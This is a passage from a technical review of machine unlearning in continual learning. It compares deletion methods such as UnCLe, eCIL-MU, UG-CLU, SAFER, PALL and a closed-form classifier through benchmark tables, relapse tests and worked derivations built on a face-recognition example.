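The second row is close to a control with no unlearning requests. Without active deletion, accuracy on the tasks to be unlearned stayed at 62.8%, so ordinary forgetting can't explain UnCLe's 10%. Fine-tuning on the retained data also preserved most of the accuracy. The last row is a poor reference for the retained tasks because its hypernetwork had barely learned them, reaching only 23.8% accuracy.

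Adhikari and colleagues also argue that deletion frees capacity for later tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, UnCLe scored 55.2% on the retained tasks, while a hypernetwork that only learned scored 50.5%. But the hypernetwork that forgot only as a result of learning later tasks scored 57.5%, so the improvement may not come from active deletion.

### What a relapse needs for comparison

A network can get better at recognising a class it has never seen. Suppose person 7's sister joins the company after person 7's deletion. Learning her face may produce features that also help recognise person 7, even in a network that never trained on person 7. If the deletion run improves by the same amount as that network, the improvement is no evidence that anything survived the deletion.

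The retrained network's 9.7% in the appendix can't settle this, because that network never trained the output layers for the deleted tasks. Adhikari and colleagues also report no spill or relapse for it. A fairer test would fit a linear probe to both networks right after the deletion and again at the end:

$$\text{excess relapse} = \big(p^{\text{del}}_{\text{end}} - p^{\text{del}}_{u}\big) - \big(p^{\text{never}}_{\text{end}} - p^{\text{never}}_{u}\big)$$

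In the earlier invented example, the never-trained reference's probe rose from 48% to 55% while the network learned other people. If the deletion run's probe rose from 62% to 70% over the same period, its excess relapse would be 1 point rather than 8. It would still end 15 points above the reference, which would be a separate and more serious problem.

The study is task-incremental. Adhikari and colleagues acknowledge that UnCLe can't delete a single class within a task, and they leave the class-incremental setting to future work. With a shared output layer, every later stage would lower the deleted class's logit, so the class could become easier to recognise from its features while its accuracy stayed at zero.

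### Deleting single classes

In *eCIL-MU*, Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) combined class-incremental learning with requests to delete single classes. They trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-10, then deleted one class, added one, deleted another and added another. To delete a class, they filtered the classifier's outputs without changing its weights.

A separate pretrained network turns each training image into a feature vector, which the system stores in a database. When asked to delete a class, the system moves the vectors it matches to that class into a second database. At test time, if an image's features closely resemble any vector in the second database, the system gives a substitute answer, such as the nearest remaining class. In the front-door example, the system would keep the feature vectors of person 7's photographs so that it could detect person 7 and give a substitute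 answer.

| | Delete one class | Add one | Delete one | Add one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference, retained classes | 95.7% | 82.3% | 95.3% | 82.0% |
| eCIL-MU, retained classes | 94.5% | 79.8% | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| Same learning method without deletions | – | 79.8% | – | 70.1% |
| eCIL-MU, deleted classes | 27.0% | 21.7% | 32.9% | 27.1% |

Adding a single class lowered even the retrained reference by 13.4 points, from 95.7% to 82.3%. eCIL-MU fell by 14.7 points at the same step, so a reader who compared only its scores before and after would blame the method for a loss that was mostly due to learning in stages.

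After the second deletion, the reference returned to 95.3%, but eCIL-MU stayed at 79.6%. An alternative method, which restores an earlier copy of the network, scored exactly 95.70% after both deletions, so the second request probably removed the class that had just arrived. A network that had never learned that class would not have forgotten the others while learning it. Exact unlearning must undo that forgetting too, because it is part of the deleted data's influence, but a filter can't do this.

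The 27% on deleted classes comes mainly from the filter's mistakes. It missed 29.1% of the deleted class's images, and the classifier had an accuracy of 95.1%, which predicts that about 28% would still get the correct label. When the filter substituted one of the five class names at random, some of those guesses were right as well:

$$0.291 \times 0.951 + 0.709 \times 0.2 \approx 0.42$$

In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the deleted class fell from 27.0% to 21.7% under the nearest-class rule after the network learned another class. The deletion had already been carried out, so ordinary forgetting probably caused the drop, but the drop makes the deletion look more effective. They give no accuracy on the deleted classes for the run without deletions, which would have shown how much the network forgot them anyway.

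Some methods build forgetting into learning, such as learning with selective forgetting, which Shibata and colleagues proposed in 2021. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method deliberately weakens selected weights to make room for new learning, so deletion is a by-product of training and can't be done on request. A baseline that Adhikari and colleagues call LWSF, apparently this method, scored 0% on deleted tasks and 31.8% on retained ones after a sequence of five datasets. UnCLe scored 94.1% on the retained tasks. Because LWSF scored so low on retained tasks, its zero on deleted ones is weak evidence of selective deletion. Separating deliberate deletion from ordinary forgetting would require a run that learned the same later tasks without any request to forget.

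UniCLUN, which Chatterjee and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses two teachers and a replay buffer. The network imitates one teacher, its own previous version, to retain old classes, and the other, a randomly initialised network, to forget the deleted ones. Adhikari and colleagues left UniCLUN out of their plots because it is effectively the same as their combination of Bad Teacher and replay.

Huang and colleagues compared UniCLUN with their own method, UG-CLU, which handles learning and deletion requests with the same kind of update. UG-CLU takes a trial step that serves the request, trains briefly on stored images from the retained classes, and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the result. Leaving out step sizes, the combined update follows

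$$(I - H)\,g_{\text{request}} + g_{\text{retained}}$$

where $g_{\text{request}}$ and $g_{\text{retained}}$ are the gradients for the request and the retained images, and $H$ describes how the loss on the retained images curves. If the curvature is 0.8 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the request keeps 20% of its effect in the first and 90% in the second. The method therefore changes the network least where the retained classes are most sensitive.

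This protection can also interfere with deletion. On CIFAR-10, adding it to a method that combines gradient ascent with training on retained images raised final accuracy from 85.4% to 89.8%, but it also raised accuracy on deleted classes from 0.3% to 4.2%. UG-CLU lowers accuracy on deleted classes to zero by weighting each image individually and restricting which model parameters can change.

The table shows a class-incremental stream on Tiny-ImageNet in which unlearning requests removed classes from several earlier stages at once. Forgetting here means the loss of accuracy on retained classes.

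| Method | Final accuracy on retained classes | Forgetting | Accuracy on deleted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and fine-tuning on retained images | 72.4% | 18.2 | 40.8% |
| Replay and SalUn | 74.6% | 14.2 | 22.4% |
| UniCLUN | 71.2% | 19.7 | 19.6% |
| Replay with both gradient ascent and retained images | 73.6% | 17.2 | 2.4% |
| UG-CLU | 76.5% | 13.7 | 2.4% |
| Joint training without the deleted classes | 85.4% | – | 0% |

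Huang and colleagues compare every method with the jointly trained network, but this comparison can't distinguish incomplete deletion from ordinary forgetting. The fine-tuning baseline helps a little because it is close to a buffer-only run. It still scored 40.8% on the deleted classes, while UG-CLU scored 2.4%. The gap suggests that active unlearning contributed a good deal, though the two methods also differ in how they learn new classes.

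The retained classes are another rough check. With UG-CLU they lost 13.7 points on average, far too little to explain a fall almost to zero. They are an imperfect control because the network kept replaying them and because deleting other classes may have damaged them.

Huang and colleagues ran a stronger test, a version of the interclass confusion test with mislabelled images in every stage of CIFAR-10. A network that had simply forgotten the images would stop giving them their wrong labels, but would not necessarily give them the correct ones. UG-CLU still gave 2.2% of the images their wrong labels and gave 78.4% their correct ones. The figures were 12.3% and 65.7% for UniCLUN, and 24.5% and 37.0% for the fine-tuning baseline. This is fairly good evidence against simple forgetting, although the test involved mislabelled images, not the removal of a whole class.

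### When one deletion undoes another

A model can relapse without learning new classes. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* tests a trained network on three deletion requests in a row, with no new learning in between. One experiment used VGGFace2, a set of face photographs with one class for each of 100 people, and deleted three people at a time. The first three columns give accuracy on people who had already been deleted. The third covers both the first and second groups.

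| Method | First group, right after deletion | First group, after the second request | First two groups, after the third | Everyone still retained, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.7% |
| SCRUB | 2.3% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 95.4% |
| SalUn | 0.7% | 37.8% | 17.7% | 92.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 36.3% | 92.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 85.0% |
| SAFER | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.5% |

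SalUn appeared to remove the first three people, but the next request brought them back to 37.8%. Gradient ascent removed them only partly, and the next request restored them almost completely. No later class could have taught the network these faces, so the information must have survived the first deletion.

A small change in the scores can make the network recognize a deleted person again. Suppose that after person 7's deletion, a photograph of person 7 scores 4 for person 7, 5 for person 3 and 2 for everyone else. The network outputs "person 3", so the deletion looks successful. Then person 3 asks for deletion, and the engineer lowers the photograph's score for person 3 to 0. Person 7's score is now the highest again, although the network's representation of person 7 hasn't changed.

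*Robust Continual Unlearning* proposes SAFER, a method that tries to prevent this by lowering the deleted class's score below those of the retained classes and spreading probability randomly among them. It also encourages the features of each retained class to stay close together.

The correct target for accuracy on deleted data can be above zero. In another experiment, a network guessed people's age groups and then had to forget individual people. Retrained networks still put the newly deleted people's photographs in the right age group 72% to 74% of the time, because they had learned about age from others. On people deleted earlier, SAFER's accuracy was 76% after the second request and 79% after the third, while the retrained networks scored 62% and 67%. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell that SAFER's high accuracy is partly legitimate and partly a sign of incomplete deletion.

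*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* studies much longer sequences, with dozens of deletion requests for networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet. When each request covered a random 1% of the training images, all five methods tested got worse at lowering accuracy on the images they had to forget. By the last request, accuracy on those images was about 33% higher on average than when the same method handled a single request.

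When each request covered a whole class, fine-tuning and two other methods also became less effective. SalUn and a method that trains on random labels still removed each new class fairly well, but many of the classes they had removed earlier returned. For SalUn, these included most of the classes removed between the 35th and 60th requests.

The paper explains both problems with a linear model. Deletion by gradient ascent increases the loss, so along some directions it pushes the weights ever further from where they started. If several requests affect the same direction $v$, and training on retained data doesn't counteract them strongly enough, the combined operation stretches $v$ by at least

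$$(1+\rho)^k$$

after $k$ requests, for some $\rho > 0$. With $\rho = 0.1$, fifty requests would stretch it more than a hundredfold. To keep the weights stable, later updates must either become small along that direction, which weakens new deletions, or move back along it, which can reverse old ones.

The proof shows that the growth follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't establish the link to the two failures. Weight updates became smaller as deletions became less effective, which fits the argument for that link. A measurement of how well each update aligns with the main direction of all the updates is less convincing, because the largest updates mostly determine that direction. These came early, so later updates could appear poorly aligned only because they were small.

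*On the Plasticity Collapse* compares each late deletion with the same method applied once, not with a retrained network. This matters little when whole classes are deleted, but a retrained network would still classify many randomly chosen deleted images correctly, so rising accuracy on them could bring the unlearned network closer to the right target. The results also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning and a method called MUNBa did so poorly on a single class deletion that any later deterioration couldn't be measured.

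*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) reports another trade-off over five successive class deletions. The method runs the forget images through the network, finds the late-layer features that respond most strongly, and weakens their incoming and outgoing weights. On CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100's twenty broader categories, accuracy on the deleted classes never exceeded 2.7% with UnAct, but exceeded 50% by the fifth request with SSD. On the twenty categories, however, UnAct's accuracy on the retained classes fell to 70.1%, compared with 85.7% for SSD. Muizz and colleagues consider SSD the better choice on the full hundred classes.

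SSD failed in the opposite way in the face experiment. It kept accuracy on deleted people at 0% but reduced accuracy on everyone else to 2% by the third request. Its settings determine how many weights it changes, and Muizz and colleagues had to use very different settings for each dataset even for single deletions. Settings that work for the original network may therefore be too weak or too destructive once several deletions have changed it.

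Muizz and colleagues found that for single deletions, masking the deleted class's output matched retraining about as closely as any method they tested, judged by accuracy on retained and deleted classes. Masking would also pass a test for relapse. If the engineer permanently blocked output 7, accuracy on person 7 would stay at zero after any number of later requests.

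## Can a method be built so that the ambiguity does not arise?

All the tests so far are run on a finished model to find out whether person 7's photographs still influence it. An alternative is to organise training so that the engineer knows in advance which stored numbers depend on those photographs. If the engineer can remove the photographs' influence from all those numbers, the deletion is exact by design, whether the model recognised person 7 in 90% of photographs before the request or in 4%.

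### Training on separate pieces of the data

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an early design of this kind, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training), in *Machine Unlearning*. The company divides its photographs at random into, say, 20 shards, trains one network on each, and has the networks vote at the door. If someone withdraws a single photograph, the company retrains only the network whose shard contained it, which is about a twentieth of the work. The company also trains each network on its shard slice by slice and saves copies along the way, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the deleted photograph was used.

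SISA handles requests to delete a few images better than requests to delete a whole class. If person 7 has 50 photographs, a random division spreads them over 18 or 19 of the 20 shards, and the company has to retrain almost all the networks. Putting all 50 in one shard would limit the retraining, but then only one of the twenty networks could vote for person 7.

Training in stages adds another obstacle, because retraining a shard requires the other photographs in it. *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* rules out SISA for this reason when the learner no longer has its earlier data.

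### A separate network for anything temporary

CLPU-DER++ needs no retraining because it isolates in advance whatever may have to go. Liu and colleagues have the user say, for each task, whether the system should learn it permanently or only for now. The system has one main network and handles four kinds of request:

| Request | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Learn a new task permanently | Trains the main network with DER++ and stores some of the task's images |
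| Learn a new task temporarily | Copies the main network, trains the copy on the task and stores some images |
| Keep a temporary task after all | Distils the copy into the main network using stored images, then discards the copy |
| Forget a temporary task | Discards the copy and the stored images |

The main network never trains on a temporary task, so discarding that task's copy leaves the main network as it would have been without the task. Deletion is exact only if no network other than the copy ever rehearses the task. However, the replay term in the published pseudocode wrongly covers every task the system currently holds, including temporary ones. If the main network rehearsed images of temporary task 2 while learning task 4, discarding task 2's copy would not undo that. After deletion, outputs closely matched those of networks never trained on the deleted task, which suggests that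 any such rehearsal had little or no effect in the experiments, but an output test can't establish that deletion was exact.

Isolation also limits transfer between tasks. Starting each temporary network from a copy of the main one, instead of from random weights, raised final accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. The main network gains nothing from a temporary task until the system merges it. Liu and colleagues attribute the method's lower accuracy compared with ordinary DER++ to the distillation used for merging, which often fails to recover everything the temporary network had learned.

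The larger drawback is memory use, since each temporary task needs a full extra network. If any employee might ask for deletion, every task is temporary. The main network then never learns anything, and the method amounts to training a separate network for each task.

### Several tasks inside one network

*Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* tries to save that memory. Its method, PALL, gives each task a mask, a list that marks which of a single network's weights the task uses. The learning procedure has four steps:

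1. Choose a small share of the weights in each layer, for instance 10%, by training an importance score for every weight along with the weights themselves.
2. Allow the task to use weights that earlier tasks trained, but keep those frozen.
3. Store the mask, freeze the newly trained weights, and give every unused weight a new random value, so that no trace of the task remains outside its mask.
4. Store a few images from the task with their logits.

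To delete a task, PALL gives new random values to the weights that the task trained and discards the task's mask and stored images. Later tasks may have been using some of those weights, so PALL briefly retrains them on the later tasks' stored images. On CIFAR-100, it had to retrain only 1% to 4% of the weights, and 50 steps of retraining raised accuracy on the remaining tasks from 70.2% to 72.4%.

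The next table compares PALL with other methods after three deletions, with results averaged over 20 random sequences. The tests are task-incremental with ten classes per task, so guessing scores 10%. PackNet and WSN also use masks, but they delete a task by discarding its mask, without changing the weights.

| Method | CIFAR-100: retained / deleted tasks | Tiny-ImageNet: retained / deleted tasks |
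|---|---|---|
| DER++ with unlearning steps | 66.8% / 46.6% | 46.5% / 34.7% |
| PackNet | 75.0% / 58.2% | 60.5% / 50.7% |
| WSN | 73.6% / 51.5% | 63.7% / 15.2% |
| PALL | 72.4% / guessing | 62.1% / guessing |
| Separate networks | 73.2% / guessing | 61.7% / guessing |

WSN's 15.2% on Tiny-ImageNet is close to guessing, although every weight that the deleted tasks trained is still in the network.

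A mask needs one bit per weight, while the weight itself needs 32. After learning all ten CIFAR-100 tasks, PALL takes up 107 MB, compared with 813 MB for ten separate networks, excluding stored images in both cases. Sharing weights also helps when each task gets very few of its own. With Tiny-ImageNet split into 100 tasks of two classes, PALL scored 86.1%, against 83.8% for a version without sharing and 86.8% for separate full-size networks.

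However, the sharing undermines the claim that deletion is exact. Suppose training on task 1 set a weight $a$ to 2, and task 2 uses it in a sum $a + b$ that should equal 3. Because $a$ is frozen, training sets $b$ to 1. When someone deletes task 1, PALL resets $a$ to a random value and then retrains it on images from task 2. But $b$ is still 1, so retraining brings $a$ back to 2. Without task 1, training could have ended with different values, such as 1.5 for each.

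In a large network, many combinations of weights fit the same images, and the retrained weights did differ from the old ones. But PALL keeps the later tasks' own weights, masks and stored logits, all of which were shaped by the deleted task's weights. It guarantees only that no remaining weight was trained directly on the deleted images, which is weaker than exact unlearning as defined earlier. Separate networks that start from random weights do achieve exact unlearning.

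None of these isolation methods can identify which task a photograph belongs to. PALL needs to be told the task to select a mask, and it can delete only whole tasks, so removing person 7 would also remove the nine other people who joined in the same stage. *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* suggests adding a component that identifies the task first, but that component would have to learn from photographs from every stage, so it would need its own exact deletion method. Training on each stage in isolation also never teaches a network to distinguish people from different stages, such as person 3 and person 14.

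### A classifier built from sums

The closed-form classifier described earlier avoids this conflict, because it learns all classes jointly and yet keeps each photograph's contribution separable. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *ACU*, use it for repeated deletion requests. With $f_j$ again standing for the frozen pretrained network's features of image $j$ and $y_j$ for its label, the output weights $W$ minimise

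$$\sum_j \lVert y_j - f_j W \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert W \rVert^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero. After dividing by two, that means

$$\sum_j f_j^\top (f_j W - y_j) + \gamma W = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives

$$(G + \gamma I)\,W = Q, \qquad G = \sum_j f_j^\top f_j, \qquad Q = \sum_j f_j^\top y_j$$

and therefore $W = (G + \gamma I)^{-1} Q$. The photographs affect $W$ only through $G$ and $Q$, and each photograph adds one term to each sum. To delete person 7, the engineer subtracts that person's terms and solves the equation again.

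Here is an example with two features, one photograph per person and $\gamma = 1$:

| | Person 3 | Person 5 | Person 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the photograph | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Weights after learning all three | (3/8, −1/8) | (−1/8, 3/8) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Weights after subtracting person 7 | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) | (0, 0) |
| Weights fitted to persons 3 and 5 only | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) | – |

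The matrix behind the first set of weights and the one behind the second are

$$G + \gamma I = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Fitting the classifier to persons 3 and 5 alone produces the same second matrix, so the weights must match. Adding person 7's terms back would restore the original weights.

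The example also shows that masking leaves an effect of person 7 in person 3's weights. If the engineer only dropped person 7's output, those weights would still be (3/8, −1/8), where the −1/8 is there only because the classifier had to distinguish person 3 from person 7. A photograph of person 7 would then score 1/4 for person 3. After the subtraction it scores 1/2, as it would in a classifier that had never seen person 7.

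Tang and colleagues store $W$ and the inverse matrix $T = (G + \gamma I)^{-1}$. If the rows of $F$ are the features of the photographs to delete and the rows of $Y$ are their labels, the updates are

$$T' = T + T F^\top (I - F T F^\top)^{-1} F T$$

$$W' = (I + T' F^\top F)\,W - T' F^\top Y$$

In the example, $F$ is the single row (1, 1) and $F T F^\top$ is 1/2. The first formula then gives a matrix with 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which is the inverse of the second matrix above. The calculation uses only the deleted photographs, no matter how many others the classifier has learned.

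### How the closed-form method performs

Tang and colleagues tested 5 and 25 successive deletion requests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, comparing each unlearned model with one retrained on the remaining images. The closed-form method differed from its retrained model by 0.00 on every measure, including weights, accuracy and the success of a membership attack. After 25 requests, SCRUB's accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-100 images differed from its retrained model's by 10.7 points. The zeros for the closed-form method follow from the algebra, so they mainly confirm that the code is correct.

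Deleting 10,000 CIFAR-100 images took 12.7 seconds in total when split into 25 requests and 18.2 seconds when split into 50. For one gradient-based method, the same change raised the total from 815 to 2,769 seconds. The increase matters because someone could slow a system down by splitting one deletion into many requests.

Tang and colleagues also report that retraining from scratch takes about 5,400 seconds per request, more than 10,000 times as long as their method. That time is presumably for training a network by gradient descent. Refitting only the closed-form layer takes a single pass over the features, so their method's speedup over that must be much smaller.

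The method removes most of the ambiguity for a stream with both new classes and deletions. In the four-run comparison, all runs would have identical features because no stage changes the pretrained network, so a linear probe fitted to the same photographs would score the same in every run. The deletion run and the never-trained reference would also have identical output weights. Learning in stages loses no accuracy compared with joint fitting, so the no-request control would show no ordinary forgetting of this kind to subtract.

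### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers the output layer and the stored matrix, but not the pretrained network. Tang and colleagues split each dataset into separate sets of images for pretraining, later learning and testing. As with the pretrained benchmarks discussed earlier, this keeps deleted images out of pretraining, but pretraining may still include other images from the same classes. The retrained model uses the same pretrained network, so comparing the two models can't reveal any influence from pretraining on those classes.

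Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't unlearn anything from pretraining, and argue that whoever supplied the pretrained network is responsible for doing so. That may not satisfy Person 7 if the supplier's data included their photographs. The guarantee would also fail if the company had fine-tuned the pretrained network on the first ten employees before freezing it, as some class-incremental methods do.

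Deletion also requires person 7's original photographs or their features. Person 7 has a separate column in $Q$, but $G$ mixes everyone's contributions. If the company has kept neither the photographs nor the features, it can't tell what to subtract from $G$. It could store a separate $G$ for each person, which takes about 295,000 distinct numbers per person when there are 768 features.

The stored matrices are sensitive because anyone who has both $T$ and $W$ can calculate $Q = T^{-1}W$. In the example this gives (1, 1) for person 7, the exact features of their only photograph. With fifty photographs, it would give the sum of their features. An exact deletion removes this information from the current model but not from older copies. Tang and colleagues argue that $T$ protects privacy because nobody can recover the dataset from it, but this does not protect against someone who also has $W$.

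### What a learner has to remember

The closed-form method can delete exactly because it stores $T$ in addition to its classification weights. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that some extra storage of this kind can be unavoidable for procedures that receive only the trained model and the examples to delete. A class-incremental learner that keeps no old data faces a similar restriction.

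The problem arises when different datasets lead to the same model. Consider a learner that returns the smallest number labelled "positive". It returns 3 whether the positive numbers are 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 80 and 90. Retraining without the 3 would give 5 in the first case and 80 in the second. A procedure that receives only the model, 3, and the request to delete the 3 can't determine which answer is right.

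Allowing approximate unlearning doesn't help much. Suppose the procedure adds a little random noise, so that a retrained model lands near its own correct answer except with probability $u$. The procedure has the same input in both cases, so its output has the same distribution in both. That output can't be near 5 and near 80 at once, so for at least one of the two answers it must miss at least half the time. The definition of approximate unlearning with $\delta = 0$ then requires

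$$\tfrac12 \le e^{\varepsilon} u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \log\frac{1}{2u}$$

With $u$ at 1%, $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.9, and it grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Radić and colleagues prove a more general version and apply it to several standard learners, including the hard-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. For this learner, no single finite $\varepsilon$ can hold for all datasets if the procedure must also return useful models, even when each request covers only one example.

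The same difficulty affects the closed-form classifier if it stores only $W$. Suppose a feature is 1 for images in some category and 0 for all others, and the labels are +1 or −1. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight for that feature is the sum of the category's labels divided by one more than the number of its examples. Two examples with opposite labels give a weight of 0, and so do six examples with three of each label. Deleting one +1 should change the weight to −1/2 in the first case and −1/6 in the second. The weight alone can't distinguish the two cases, but the feature's entry in $T$ can, since it is 1/3 in the first and 1/7 in the second.

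Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model must store to support exact deletion. They consider the learner that returns the smallest positive number, with 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 possible positions. In their construction, the ordinary output contains 10 bits of information about the dataset, but supporting exact deletion of up to 100 examples requires at least 1,000 bits. For the closed-form classifier, they construct a family of 8,000-example datasets that all produce weights of zero, so the weights contain no information about which dataset produced them. Exact deletion of single examples still requires about 1,585 bits.

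A deletion procedure for the door classifier, however well designed, may therefore lack the information it needs. Even if person 7 already scores zero, the engineer may be unable to calculate what person 3's weights would have been without person 7. Storing more would help, but the company would then have to keep more information about everyone else to delete one person.

These are worst-case results, and Radić and colleagues have not yet applied them to modern deep networks. Large networks already memorise much of their training data, and it is an open question whether a deletion procedure could use that. The bounds also assume that people may ask to delete any small set of examples. If the company accepts only requests to delete whole tasks and trains a separate network for each task, it can delete exactly without storing anything beyond those networks, but it has to choose this design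 before training begins.
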